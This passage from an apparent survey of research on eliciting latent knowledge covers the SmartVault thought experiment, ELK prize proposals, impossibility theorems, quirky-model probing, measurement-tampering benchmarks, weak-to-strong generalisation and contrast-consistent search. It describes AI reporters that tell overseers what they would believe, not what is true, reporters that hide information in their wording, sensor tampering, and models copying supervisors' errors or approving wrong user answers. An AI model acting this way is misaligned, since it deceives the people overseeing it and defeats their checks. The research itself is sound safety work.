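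The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and uses nothing else the predictor has worked out. It then makes the inferences a human would make after seeing the video and actions, and answers from those inferences.

An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose a human gives the diamond a 90% chance of surviving the night, and expects the camera to show a diamond 99% of the time if it is there and 2% of the time if it is gone. If the video shows a diamond, the probability that it is there is

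(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.02) ≈ 99.8%

Suppose the human doesn't understand the actions, which end with a perfect fake on the pedestal, and the predictor's nodes assign a 3% probability to the real diamond still being there. Each reporter calculates correctly, but the direct translator answers "No" and the human simulator answers "Yes".

| Episode | Could it be in the training data? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
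|---|---|---|---|
| A trap stops the robber | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No |
| The robber hangs a crooked photograph in front of the camera | Yes | No | No |
| The AI's plan leaves a perfect fake | No | No | Yes |

### Why training does not choose the honest reporter

If people label every training episode correctly, both reporters get every answer right and have the same loss, the total penalty that training tries to reduce. Which one training produces then depends on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

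Systematic errors in the human labels lead training to favour the simulator over the direct translator, just as labels that contain common misconceptions favour a probe of opinion over a probe of truth. Suppose people label 1,000 episodes and get 10 wrong, all of them thefts hidden from the camera by a convincing photograph. The direct translator outputs that the diamond is gone, so training counts 10 errors against it. The simulator makes the same mistake as the labellers and has no errors. If the labellers had instead pressed the wrong key 10 times, a simulation of their beliefs would not reproduce the slips, and both reporters would have 10 errors.

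Even a low rate of systematic error can therefore do harm. Christiano and colleagues think that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. To keep errors rare or harmless, they would count an answer as wrong only when the labeller is confident that another answer is better. They would also train an AI critic to point out how the labeller might be mistaken, and recheck the few examples that have an unusual influence on the result. They consider this problem easier than inductive bias, which would remain even if the labels were perfect.

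They test remedies in a two-player game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible world in which the method yields a bad reporter. The breaker's case can be unlikely, but the question must be straightforward, the reporter's answer must be plainly wrong, and the model must have the information to do better. The counterexamples below therefore show that the remedies are not guaranteed to work, but a remedy that loses the game might still work on every system that anyone builds.

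### Better labels

One remedy is to take the labels from a person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then says what really happened, since the operator knows more than an onlooker. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An onlooker thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds no sign of tampering. A reporter that simulates the onlooker gets this episode wrong, so the direct translator now has the lower loss.

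But a reporter could also simulate a more thorough human who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would agree with the operator's labels and still miss any attack that humans don't understand. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human knows about.

AI assistants could help people understand more of what the predictor represents, so that the labels come from better-informed humans. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and do this as well as possible. Even then, explaining something may take far more computation than predicting it. They give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a stronger version might take much less computation than training a model that can explain why a given protein folds as it does. If developers can use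 only a little more computation than the predictor required, the predictor may still represent things that the assisted humans do not understand, and a simulator of those humans would fail to report them.

A more speculative method, imitative generalisation, searches for the change to the human's Bayes net that would most improve human predictions. It might find a net as good as the predictor's. But the best net for prediction may have no node for diamonds or robbers, and people who adopted it would not know how to use it to answer a question about the diamond.

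This is an example of an ontology mismatch, in which the predictor and the human describe the world with different variables. When the Alignment Research Center announced a contest for new proposals, it described the hard case as one where the predictor's net accurately reflects features of reality that the human's net lacks even after AI assistance. In the textbook example, the predictor works with atoms and the human works with solid objects. Christiano and colleagues think such a tidy mismatch is unlikely. They worry more about a messy one, in which much of the predictor's computation matches no concept a human would recognise, and they point out that large language models already contain a lot of computation that nobody can interpret.

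### Penalties on the reporter

If the data cannot separate the two reporters, training could penalise a property that only the simulator has. Complexity seems a good candidate, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how humans reason about the world, while the translator needs only a rule linking each human concept to the predictor's nodes. But the human's model has a fixed size, and the translator's rules get longer as the predictor's variables become more remote from human ones, so the translator could become the more complex of the two.

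Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. They imagine humans who see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and who think in terms of objects that stay still, flicker or move. The predictor tracks every cell. A reporter that translates the predictor's cells into the humans' objects must store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, and these patterns grow in proportion to the size of the objects. The rules for how objects behave, which a reporter needs to simulate the humans, grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, simulating the humans therefore takes a shorter program than translating.

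A penalty on computation time might work better. The simulator has to run through the human's model to answer even a single question, whereas the translator can look up something the predictor has already inferred. The penalty fails if human inference is easy on the training questions, because the simulator then needs a fixed amount of computation, while the translator's can grow with the size of the predictor. Harder questions help only if the translator can answer them with less computation than the simulator. Both reporters might be unable to answer questions about an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever dataset that would favour the translator, and they found this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones.

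*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising reporters for relying on variables that the predictor computes late. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has inferred that a robber takes the diamond, but a simulator needs the whole video, which the predictor computes last, because the robber's screen might later tear and reveal the theft. Training could therefore penalise a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the activations it reads.

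Sometimes, though, the predictor can compute what people will believe before it computes what happened. Suppose a robber first makes the camera show a safe diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft takes place when it can already determine that no human will believe it did. A reporter under pressure to answer early would then output that the diamond is safe. For the same reason, probing an early layer of a language model would not by itself prevent the probe from picking up what humans would believe.

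Another option is to penalize reporters that work with many predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor. It might depend on whether node 38 equals node 187, a comparison that would be meaningless in another network. A simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it would work with any predictor that stores these in the same format. However, a simulator could avoid the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and outputting nonsense when attached to a different one. This adds little to the simulator if the predictor has a short description, which even a huge predictor can have. For example, a few physical laws can govern a simulation with an enormous number of atoms.

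The last penalty in the series targets answers that do not fit together across episodes. Christiano and colleagues work through a case in which a harmless-looking pattern of memory access, X, is the first step towards corrupting the camera. When X occurs, the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49% and a successful defence of the diamond 1%, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. The human does not know what X does and considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, at 1% each. Whenever the diamond looks safe, the simulator therefore treats the two explanations as equally good. Over many episodes with X, the reporters give these answers:

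| Reporter | Tampering | Successful defence | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | about 6% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and a successful defence are almost mutually exclusive, though nothing in the vault connects them. This correlation comes from inferring causes from the video, so penalising such correlations would favour the translator.

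A reporter could avoid this penalty too, by starting from the simulator's answers and adjusting them wherever a human check would find a suspicious pattern. It would need information about the direction in which human expectations are wrong, but it might not need the full predictor. A model twice the size of the human's model could be enough, and using it would take a tiny fraction of the computation needed to translate from a predictor a trillion times the size of the human's model. Christiano and colleagues admit that this argument has gaps, and that there may be a consistency check that a dishonest reporter could pass only with a great deal of computation.

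### The most hopeful approaches and the prize round

Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. A translator's answers meet this expectation because the predictor itself links the two facts, while a simulator's do so because it searches for a story that a human would find coherent. Tracing the source of the consistency could therefore distinguish the two reporters, but Christiano and colleagues had no definition of a "reason" for consistency that a training method could use.

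They also hoped to combine the penalties with imitative generalisation. If the penalties forced a bad reporter to do some honest translation along with its shortcuts, people might be able to identify the shortcuts and remove them. Another hope was to describe the translator indirectly. A few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, might be enough to identify the right variable in the predictor.

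"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" advises anyone who has to deal with a powerful AI at short notice to train many reporters with different data and penalties, and to distrust a plan if even one of them reports tampering. One alarm is enough because a reporter that has gone wrong has most likely become something like a human simulator, which would report tampering only if a human would. Researchers could do the same with belief probes, although probes trained on the same labels may well share a fault.

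According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the contest in early 2022 drew 197 proposals. Of these, 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000, and 24 more received $1,000 each. To win, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample published by then. The organisers were surprised by how many people had arrived at the same ideas, most of which the organisers had already considered.

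The largest group of winning proposals rewarded a reporter for being useful to a second AI, for example by helping it guess the predictor's activations. Honest answers carry information about the vault that a human simulator's answers lack. But a reporter can also hide information in its answers by varying the wording or by choosing what to say about things that nobody can check. If the rules forbid the simpler tricks, it may still encode information in which of the many stories that fit the video it tells. The Alignment Research Center counted this possibility as an additional pessimistic assumption, and it gave prizes to proposals that forced it to make such an assumption.

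Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that a reporter's answers should change gradually. If a robber attempts a series of thefts, each time raising a screen in front of the camera twice as fast as before, then at the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames and no human could notice it. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalise such jumps when the predictor's state has hardly changed. This assumes that similar internal states represent similar situations. If the predictor stored its picture of the world as sentences, adding "not" would change its state slightly but the meaning greatly, and an honest reporter's answers would have to jump too.

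Abram Demski's winning idea resembles the experiments in which Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along a probe's direction. It changes the predictor's state just enough to alter one of the reporter's answers, reruns the later computation, and looks at what happens to the other answers. None of the entries solved the problem. In its announcement, the Alignment Research Center had already said it doubted that better data alone could solve it, and that training would probably have to consider how a model computes its answers as well as the answers themselves.

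### Is a linear probe too small to simulate a human?

The reporter in the SmartVault could be a large network, whereas a linear probe for Gemma 3 4B has only 2,560 weights and a constant. Nobody could fit a model of human reasoning into 2,561 numbers, so it may seem that a linear probe cannot be a human simulator.

However, the probe does not have to simulate a human if the language model already does. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and what people write depends on what they believe. A model that represents common opinion will better predict how a quiz answer or a forum post continues. If its activations contain a direction for "people would accept this", a linear probe can read it as easily as a direction for "this is true".

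A predictor that forecasts human behaviour well already contains a model of humans, and Christiano and colleagues think it almost inevitable that a reporter trained jointly with it would reuse that model. They also mention that one might find a neuron that stands for "the human thinks there is a diamond". They did not make reuse their main case, because a method that prevented it might still allow a large reporter to build its own model of humans. Linear probes are too simple to build such a model, so only reuse matters for them.

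The equation from the previous section can be adapted to show what would happen. Suppose that every activation is

a = m + τ·g + h·k

where *m*, τ and *g* stand for the same things as before, and *h* is +1 if people would accept the statement and −1 if they would reject it. The direction *k* represents human opinion and is at right angles to *g*, the direction for truth. On questions that people answer correctly, h = τ, so the class-mean direction is proportional to g + k. On questions that people get wrong, h = −τ, and a statement's score, measured from *m*, is

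(g + k)·(τ·g − τ·k) = τ(|g|² − |k|²)

If *k* is longer than *g*, the probe is perfect on the training questions and ranks every true statement below every false one on the questions that people get wrong. This depends on how strongly the model represents each feature, not on the number of weights in the probe.

Researchers could make *k* cancel out by training on as many common misconceptions as ordinary questions, as balanced negation removed *s*. Even then, a model could represent "most people believe this" along one direction and "the best experts would conclude this" along another. The probe could then read expert opinion on questions that no human can settle.

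Limiting a probe's size rules out a simulator that does its own reasoning, but it can also rule out a direct translator. For Christiano and colleagues, the hard cases are those in which a human concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals, and a linear probe cannot compute such a function. In those cases, the probe might still find human opinion, if the model happened to represent that more simply.

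So far this argument is only about what models might represent. Researchers have since looked for evidence of what models do represent by studying test models that they trained to give wrong answers. Contrast-consistent search is an attempt to do without human labels.

### Two theorems about imperfect evaluators

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalized the argument with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. *Y* is the true answer to a question, *D* is the agent's answer, and *E* is the answer an evaluator believes is correct. The agent gets a reward of 1 if *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise.

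They distinguish honest answers from true ones. The answer *y* is honest if the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent observes, makes no other value more probable:

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ

An honest agent can thus give a wrong answer if it holds a mistaken belief. An evaluation simulator gives the answer the evaluator would consider correct. The term covers the human simulator and agents that have learned to match an automated evaluator.

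The first theorem concerns evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. With such an evaluator, every robustly capable agent, meaning one whose answers always maximise expected reward, is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. This follows because the reward depends on matching the evaluator, so when the most likely verdict and the most likely truth differ, the agent maximises expected reward by giving the verdict.

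Friedl and colleagues make the earlier point about systematic errors more exact with the example of an agent that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Suppose programs with a certain rare trick are always faulty, and the engineer approves 70% of them. The agent is rewarded 70% of the time if it calls them correct and 30% of the time if it calls them faulty, so it does better by repeating the engineer's mistake. If the engineer approved only 30% of them, the agent would earn more reward by answering honestly, despite the engineer's errors. The theorem therefore depends on what the agent can predict about the errors, not just on how many there are.

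Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy does not favour any robustly capable agent over another, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares a reward for true answers with a reward for agreeing with the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is always right, the same behaviour is best under both. An agent that aims only to agree with the evaluator will therefore do perfectly in training, then give wrong answers afterwards when the evaluator is mistaken.

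Both results assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same set of variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This leaves out ontology mismatch. The assumption makes the developers' task easier, which means that the human simulator would remain a problem even if people and AI systems shared all their concepts. (The theorem about learnable mistakes also has technical conditions, for instance that the agent's answer affects nothing but its reward.)

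The assumption of indifference limits the impossibility theorem much more. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Actual training methods favour some solutions over others, and the theorem gives no probability that they will favour the simulator. It shows that developers cannot be certain of getting an honest agent if they have no reason to think that their method favours one. The penalties in the SmartVault report were meant to provide such a reason.

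The impossibility result applies to training that depends only on an agent's behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that use a model's internals. Two agents that behave identically in training can still compute their answers differently, and examining the computation might reveal which one was honest. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback during training, but they do not propose a particular method or show that one would work.

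A belief probe can have the same problem as the SmartVault's reporter, which also reads the predictor's internal state. Researchers normally choose a probe's direction by how well its scores match their labels, so they can't distinguish two directions that match equally well, just as they can't distinguish two agents that behave alike. The usual penalty on large weights does favour one direction, but it is the one whose feature separates the two classes most widely, and that feature could be human opinion. To identify the direction that tracks the model's own belief, researchers need other evidence, such as how the model's later computation uses each direction when the two disagree.

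## Models trained to give answers they represent as wrong

The SmartVault report explains how a reporter could pass every check and still repeat human errors, but not how likely this is. To measure that, researchers need cases where they know the truth and the model has a reason to output something else. Several groups began building such cases in 2023. Their results are early and come from models far weaker than today's.

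### Alice's answers and Bob's

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained "quirky" models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. For example, if Bob always makes the first digit of a sum one too large, the model should accept "23 + 14 = 37" in Alice's prompts and "23 + 14 = 47" in Bob's. Because the errors follow a rule, the model can learn them, and the researchers know both the true answer and Bob's answer to every question.

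They built 12 datasets, ranging from arithmetic to general knowledge, and trained eight base models on them, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They mainly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them.

They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In the most demanding version, the probes saw only Alice's easy questions and had to classify Bob's hard ones. This imitates the position of someone who can label simple cases from a trustworthy source but needs answers to difficult ones from an untrustworthy source. Several kinds of probe would do well in training and then behave differently in the test:

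| What the probe tracks | Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | Right | Right |
| Whether the model is about to accept it | Right | Wrong wherever Bob errs |
| Whether Alice would accept it, whoever the prompt names | Right | Right |
| A shortcut that works only on easy questions | Right | Close to guessing |

A high score on Bob's hard questions is therefore good evidence that a probe does more than predict the model's answer. But the probe could still be reading what Alice would say, because Alice is right about hard questions too. Unlike Alice and Bob, the human in the SmartVault is right about the easy episodes and wrong about some of the hard ones.

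### How much the probes recovered

Logistic regression on contrast pairs was the best of the seven probing methods. A contrast pair is two copies of a question with opposite answers appended, and the probe uses the activations from both. Mallen and colleagues report that this probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data.

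These percentages are not AUROCs. They compare the probe with the model's own answers:

(probe's AUROC with Bob − answers' AUROC with Bob) / (answers' AUROC with Alice − answers' AUROC with Bob)

Suppose the model's answers have an AUROC of 0.95 in Alice's prompts and 0.35 in Bob's. A probe that recovers 89% of the gap has an AUROC of 0.35 + 0.89 × 0.60, or about 0.88, in Bob's prompts, and one that recovers 75% has an AUROC of 0.80. A probe that only predicted the model's answers would stay at 0.35 and recover nothing. As with Garg's formula, a starting point below chance inflates the result. With these invented values, random guessing would recover 25% of the gap, because its AUROC is 0.5.

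The probes transferred best in the middle layers, probably because the early layers have not yet computed the correct answer and the last ones prepare the answer that the name calls for. In a real application, nobody could pick the layer by checking the probes against the truth in the untrusted contexts. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did almost as well as at its best layer on questions like those it was trained on. This rule worked here, but for negation it could have picked one of the early-layer probes that Poulis and colleagues found to rank negated sentences backwards.

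*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* also tests mechanistic anomaly detection, a less ambitious method because it doesn't try to recover the right answer. A detector learns what the model's internal computation normally looks like and flags cases that differ. It separated Bob's prompts from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.95. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many kinds of detector. Some did very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. They think the technique may suit low-stakes uses but needs further advances before it can be relied on in high-stakes ones. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats the first paper's probing experiment on recurrent networks, which carry information forward in a fixed-size state instead of looking back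 at every earlier token.

### Sensors that can be fooled

Bob's errors depend on a single word in the prompt, whereas the misleading evidence in the SmartVault comes from the situation itself. The AI system has to understand that situation to predict what the camera will show. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets with this structure.

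One is a SmartVault written in Python. Each example is a short program in which a vault starts out holding a diamond, and a protector and a robber then act on it. Three lines of code at the end of the program act as sensors. They check how shiny the vault's contents are, how hard they are, and whether a printed description of the vault contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks so that they always succeed. All three sensors then report a diamond that is no longer there. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive and count it as tampering. In a real positive, all three sensors report a diamond and it is there.

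The examples are divided into a trusted set and an untrusted set. Actions in the trusted set are simple and never fool all the sensors, so the readings can serve as truth labels. In the untrusted set, some actions fool all the sensors, and the developers have only the readings. Of the 20,000 untrusted training examples in the diamond data, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives.

A language model first learns to predict the sensor readings, as the predictor in the SmartVault does. The task is then to rank real positives above fake ones without any examples labelled as fake. A perfect human simulator, which relies on the sensor readings, would give both kinds the same score and have an AUROC of 0.5.

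The method closest to a belief probe freezes this model and trains a linear probe on the trusted set alone. In one dataset, the stories are about an AI system that has to reach a profit target. The probe's AUROC on this dataset was well below 0.5, so it tended to rank stories in which the AI deceives its auditors above stories in which it makes the money. Roger and colleagues infer that some feature that distinguishes real from fake positives points the wrong way when the probe generalises from the trusted set. Negation produced the same kind of reversal, but here nobody has identified the feature.

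Other methods use failed tampering. If someone fools only two of the three sensors, the readings disagree, and the developers can see that something is wrong. A probe trained to separate these examples from trusted ones may then detect similar activations when all three sensors have been fooled. Another method removes the direction that separates examples with all-positive readings from the rest, then trains a probe on the trusted set, in the hope that a probe that cannot use the readings will use the truth instead.

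| Dataset | Sensors | An example of tampering | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness, printed description | Rewriting the code that the checks run | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank, transaction records | Forging the bank's website | All three of the more elaborate probes beat the baselines |
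| Text edited under certain conditions | Whether the edited text contains positive emotion, predictions or a film reference | Another edit adds the same feature | Two probes beat the baselines |
| Correctness of computer code | Test cases | Code for x + y returns 2x, and every test has x equal to y | No method beat the baselines |

The ceiling, a probe trained on the true labels, was almost perfect on the stories. Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about how close the other methods came to it on two datasets. When they describe the diamond results, they write that no method comes close, but in their summary of the datasets they write that four do. In their discussion, they write that some methods almost match the ceiling on the stories, but they deny this in the results section. They consistently report that every method fell clearly short on the other two datasets. On the code dataset,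 the ceiling itself was low because the models were not good at predicting whether code would pass its tests (an AUROC of about 0.8, against 0.93 or more for the diamond sensors).

The fixed datasets also make the task easier, because no AI system was searching for tampering that would get past the probe, as the SmartVault's planner might. In the text and code datasets, failed tampering leaves no strong evidence, which may be why the methods did worse there.

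### Copying a weaker supervisor's mistakes

Roger and colleagues' trusted labels are correct, whereas *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studies labels with systematic errors. The OpenAI team trained small language models on tasks with true labels, had these weak supervisors label new examples, and trained much larger models from the GPT-4 family on those labels. They also trained the large models on true labels to measure how well they could perform. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels 70%, and the large model trained on true labels 80%, then the model trained on the supervisor's labels has recovered half the gap.

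On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between itself and a supervisor comparable to GPT-2. On the task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. The students outperformed their supervisors but still copied some of their errors. Burns and colleagues measured this copying by how often the student agreed with the supervisor. If a supervisor labels 70 of 100 examples correctly and the student agrees with 80 of its labels, at most 70 of those agreements can be on correct labels, so the student has repeated at least 10 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes. In every kind of task, agreement under ordinary training was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

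The copying also grew during training. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires true labels. Burns and colleagues got a similar benefit without true labels by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. When the two models differed most, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

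Larger students repeated fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues warn against taking this as reassurance about the human simulator. Their students had never learned to predict a small language model's errors, whereas a model trained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting human errors, so it could find a human supervisor much easier to copy. They also used linear probes to compare random errors with errors that the student could reproduce perfectly, because the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features. The structure of the errors mattered a lot, and students generalised better from errors that were hard to imitate.

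Later studies have not settled whether larger models copy their supervisors less. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) found that larger students agreed less with weak supervisors when training used the confidence reward or passed the labels through models of intermediate size. With ordinary training, agreement stayed about the same. Lower agreement doesn't prove better judgement, since a student can also reject correct labels.

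Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, studied approval of whatever the user says, a mistake that is very easy to imitate. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for rejecting it and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting it, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. After ordinary training, the model accepted 48% of the wrong answers, about as many as before training. When the prompts stated the evaluator's suggestibility, and the final test specified an evaluator with none, the rate fell to 22% on average. The rate varied widely between runs, however, and three of the nine runs kept the original habit. Because the improvement depends on the model adapting its answers to the evaluator described in the prompt, it does not show that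 the model would be honest if the description were wrong.

### Are the test models too easy to read?

A quirky model learned arithmetic before it was fine-tuned. The fine-tuning only had to add Bob's rule and a way of choosing between his answer and the correct one, which was still rewarded on Alice's prompts. It would not be surprising if a probe could still find the correct answer. A model that learned to give human answers throughout its training might never have represented the correct answer as clearly, or might represent the human answer much more strongly. Mallen and colleagues raise a version of this objection themselves.

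Fine-tuning on faulty labels can even make the truth easier for a probe to read. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes with true labels on the final activations of a strong model, and the probes averaged 72% accuracy. After they fine-tuned the model on a weak supervisor's labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned entirely on true labels. Most of the weak labels were presumably right, so the training organised the model's activations around the task. If quirky models show a similar effect, their probe results would overstate how well the same probes work on a model without such training.

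There is also more direct evidence that lightly altered models are unusual. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, with their originals. The differences in activations revealed that purpose even on unrelated text, and they completely overpowered the traces of ordinary chat training. The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when building test models. These results support the objection only indirectly, because they show that a quirk is easy to detect without showing the same for the knowledge beneath it.

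But fine-tuning can also make a model represent a falsehood much as it represents true statements, as happened with a false baking temperature in the model that Slocum and colleagues retrained. None of that model's new training documents rewarded the right temperature, whereas the quirky models are rewarded for the right answer on Alice's prompts. Whether a model still has to use the truth for some task may matter more than how long it was trained. If so, there is some hope for the SmartVault's predictor, which has to track where the diamond is to predict the video. Probes still had trouble with the models in the tampering benchmark, which have a similar need, although their tasks differ too much from those of the quirky models for a direct comparison.

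Another weakness of these tests is that people can answer even the hard questions, and the models may have seen similar questions with correct answers during pretraining. Burns and colleagues checked this with image models trained without labels. They trained linear probes on the models' activations, using labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The better probe was right 64.2% of the time. The ceiling for its model was 74.9%, so the probe recovered about 42% of the gap between AlexNet and that ceiling. So a model can represent categories it was never taught in a way that a probe can use, and faulty labels can be enough to find part of them.

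Their chess experiment gave less support for easy-to-hard generalisation. Models fine-tuned on correct solutions to easy puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones, but on the hardest they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. The experiment tested fine-tuning rather than probing, and a small model may be unable to solve a hard puzzle at all, in which case there is no knowledge to elicit. Still, the result shows that training on correct answers to easy questions does not always improve answers to hard ones.

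A harder version of the Alice and Bob test could add a third character, Carol, who answers easy questions correctly and hard ones by a faulty but learnable rule. Researchers would train the probe on Carol's easy questions and test it on her hard ones. The correct labels on the easy questions would fit both the truth and Carol's opinion, just as the SmartVault's training labels fit both reporters. To answer the objection about light fine-tuning, the model would also have to learn about Carol from varied text throughout its training, as language models learn what people believe.

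## Training without labels: contrast-consistent search and the inserted opinions

Nearly all the probes discussed so far learned from labels, so on hard questions they can pick up the labellers' mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed training a probe on questions without labelled answers. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to a question. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on their negated sentences, it did little better than guessing. Later experiments showed that it can also learn to detect properties unrelated to truth, such as whether a text ends in "Banana".

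### Why Burns wanted to avoid labels

Burns and colleagues wanted a probe that would not inherit human mistakes. Burns's companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits* (2022), adds that an unlabelled probe's success on ordinary questions may be better evidence about hard questions than a labelled probe's success. A labelled probe has to generalise from easy questions to hard ones, while researchers can train an unlabelled probe directly on the hard ones.

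Burns guesses that current models represent little more than what a human would say is true, while future models may also represent their own beliefs. If he is right, good results on current models may come from reading human opinion.

Burns and colleagues look for truth without labels by using the rule that if a statement is true, its negation is false. They expected few other features in a language model to follow this rule. Burns accepts in his post that human beliefs do, and that what a deceptive AI would say might too. But he thinks a model has little reason to work out whether a specific person, such as Bill Gates, would accept an answer unless the prompt mentions that person. Researchers could then find all the truth-like features by repeating the search, each time looking for one uncorrelated with those already found. Burns imagines that one to three bits of information would be enough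 to choose among them, which means two to eight candidates.

He suggests choosing between the features with questions that only a superhuman model could answer. A feature for human opinion should give these about even odds, while a feature for the model's own belief should give a confident answer. This works only if people recognize that they don't know the answers. It fails in the SmartVault, where a person looking at a perfect fake is confident that the diamond is safe.

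### How the method works

CCS uses contrast pairs. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", one text, x⁺, ends in "Yes" and the other, x⁻, ends in "No". The researchers run the model on both texts and record its activations φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻) at the last token.

The two activations differ for at least two reasons: one text is true and the other false, but one also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that only detected "Yes" would give the two halves of every pair opposite scores, and it would be useless. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average "Yes" activation, μ⁺, from each "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation, μ⁻, from each "No" activation:

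φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

This step, called normalisation, leaves the two groups with the same average. A linear probe then converts each activation into a probability *p* that the text is true, using the same formula as logistic regression. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of this loss over all pairs:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, for confidence, requires one of the two probabilities to be close to 0. On its own, the confidence term would allow the probe to call both texts false.

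| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, Burns and colleagues averaged p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and read a result above 0.5 as "Yes". But the last two rows of the table have the same loss, so training does not favor a perfect probe over one that gets every answer backwards. They therefore scored each probe's answers on the test questions both as given and reversed, and kept the higher accuracy. This takes one bit of information from the test labels, and it means that no probe can score below 50%.

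They also describe a way to choose the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. Whichever group the probe puts the joint statement in must then be the false one. However, people who accept one statement and reject the other will also reject the joint statement, so this method wouldn't show whether the probe reads truth or opinion.

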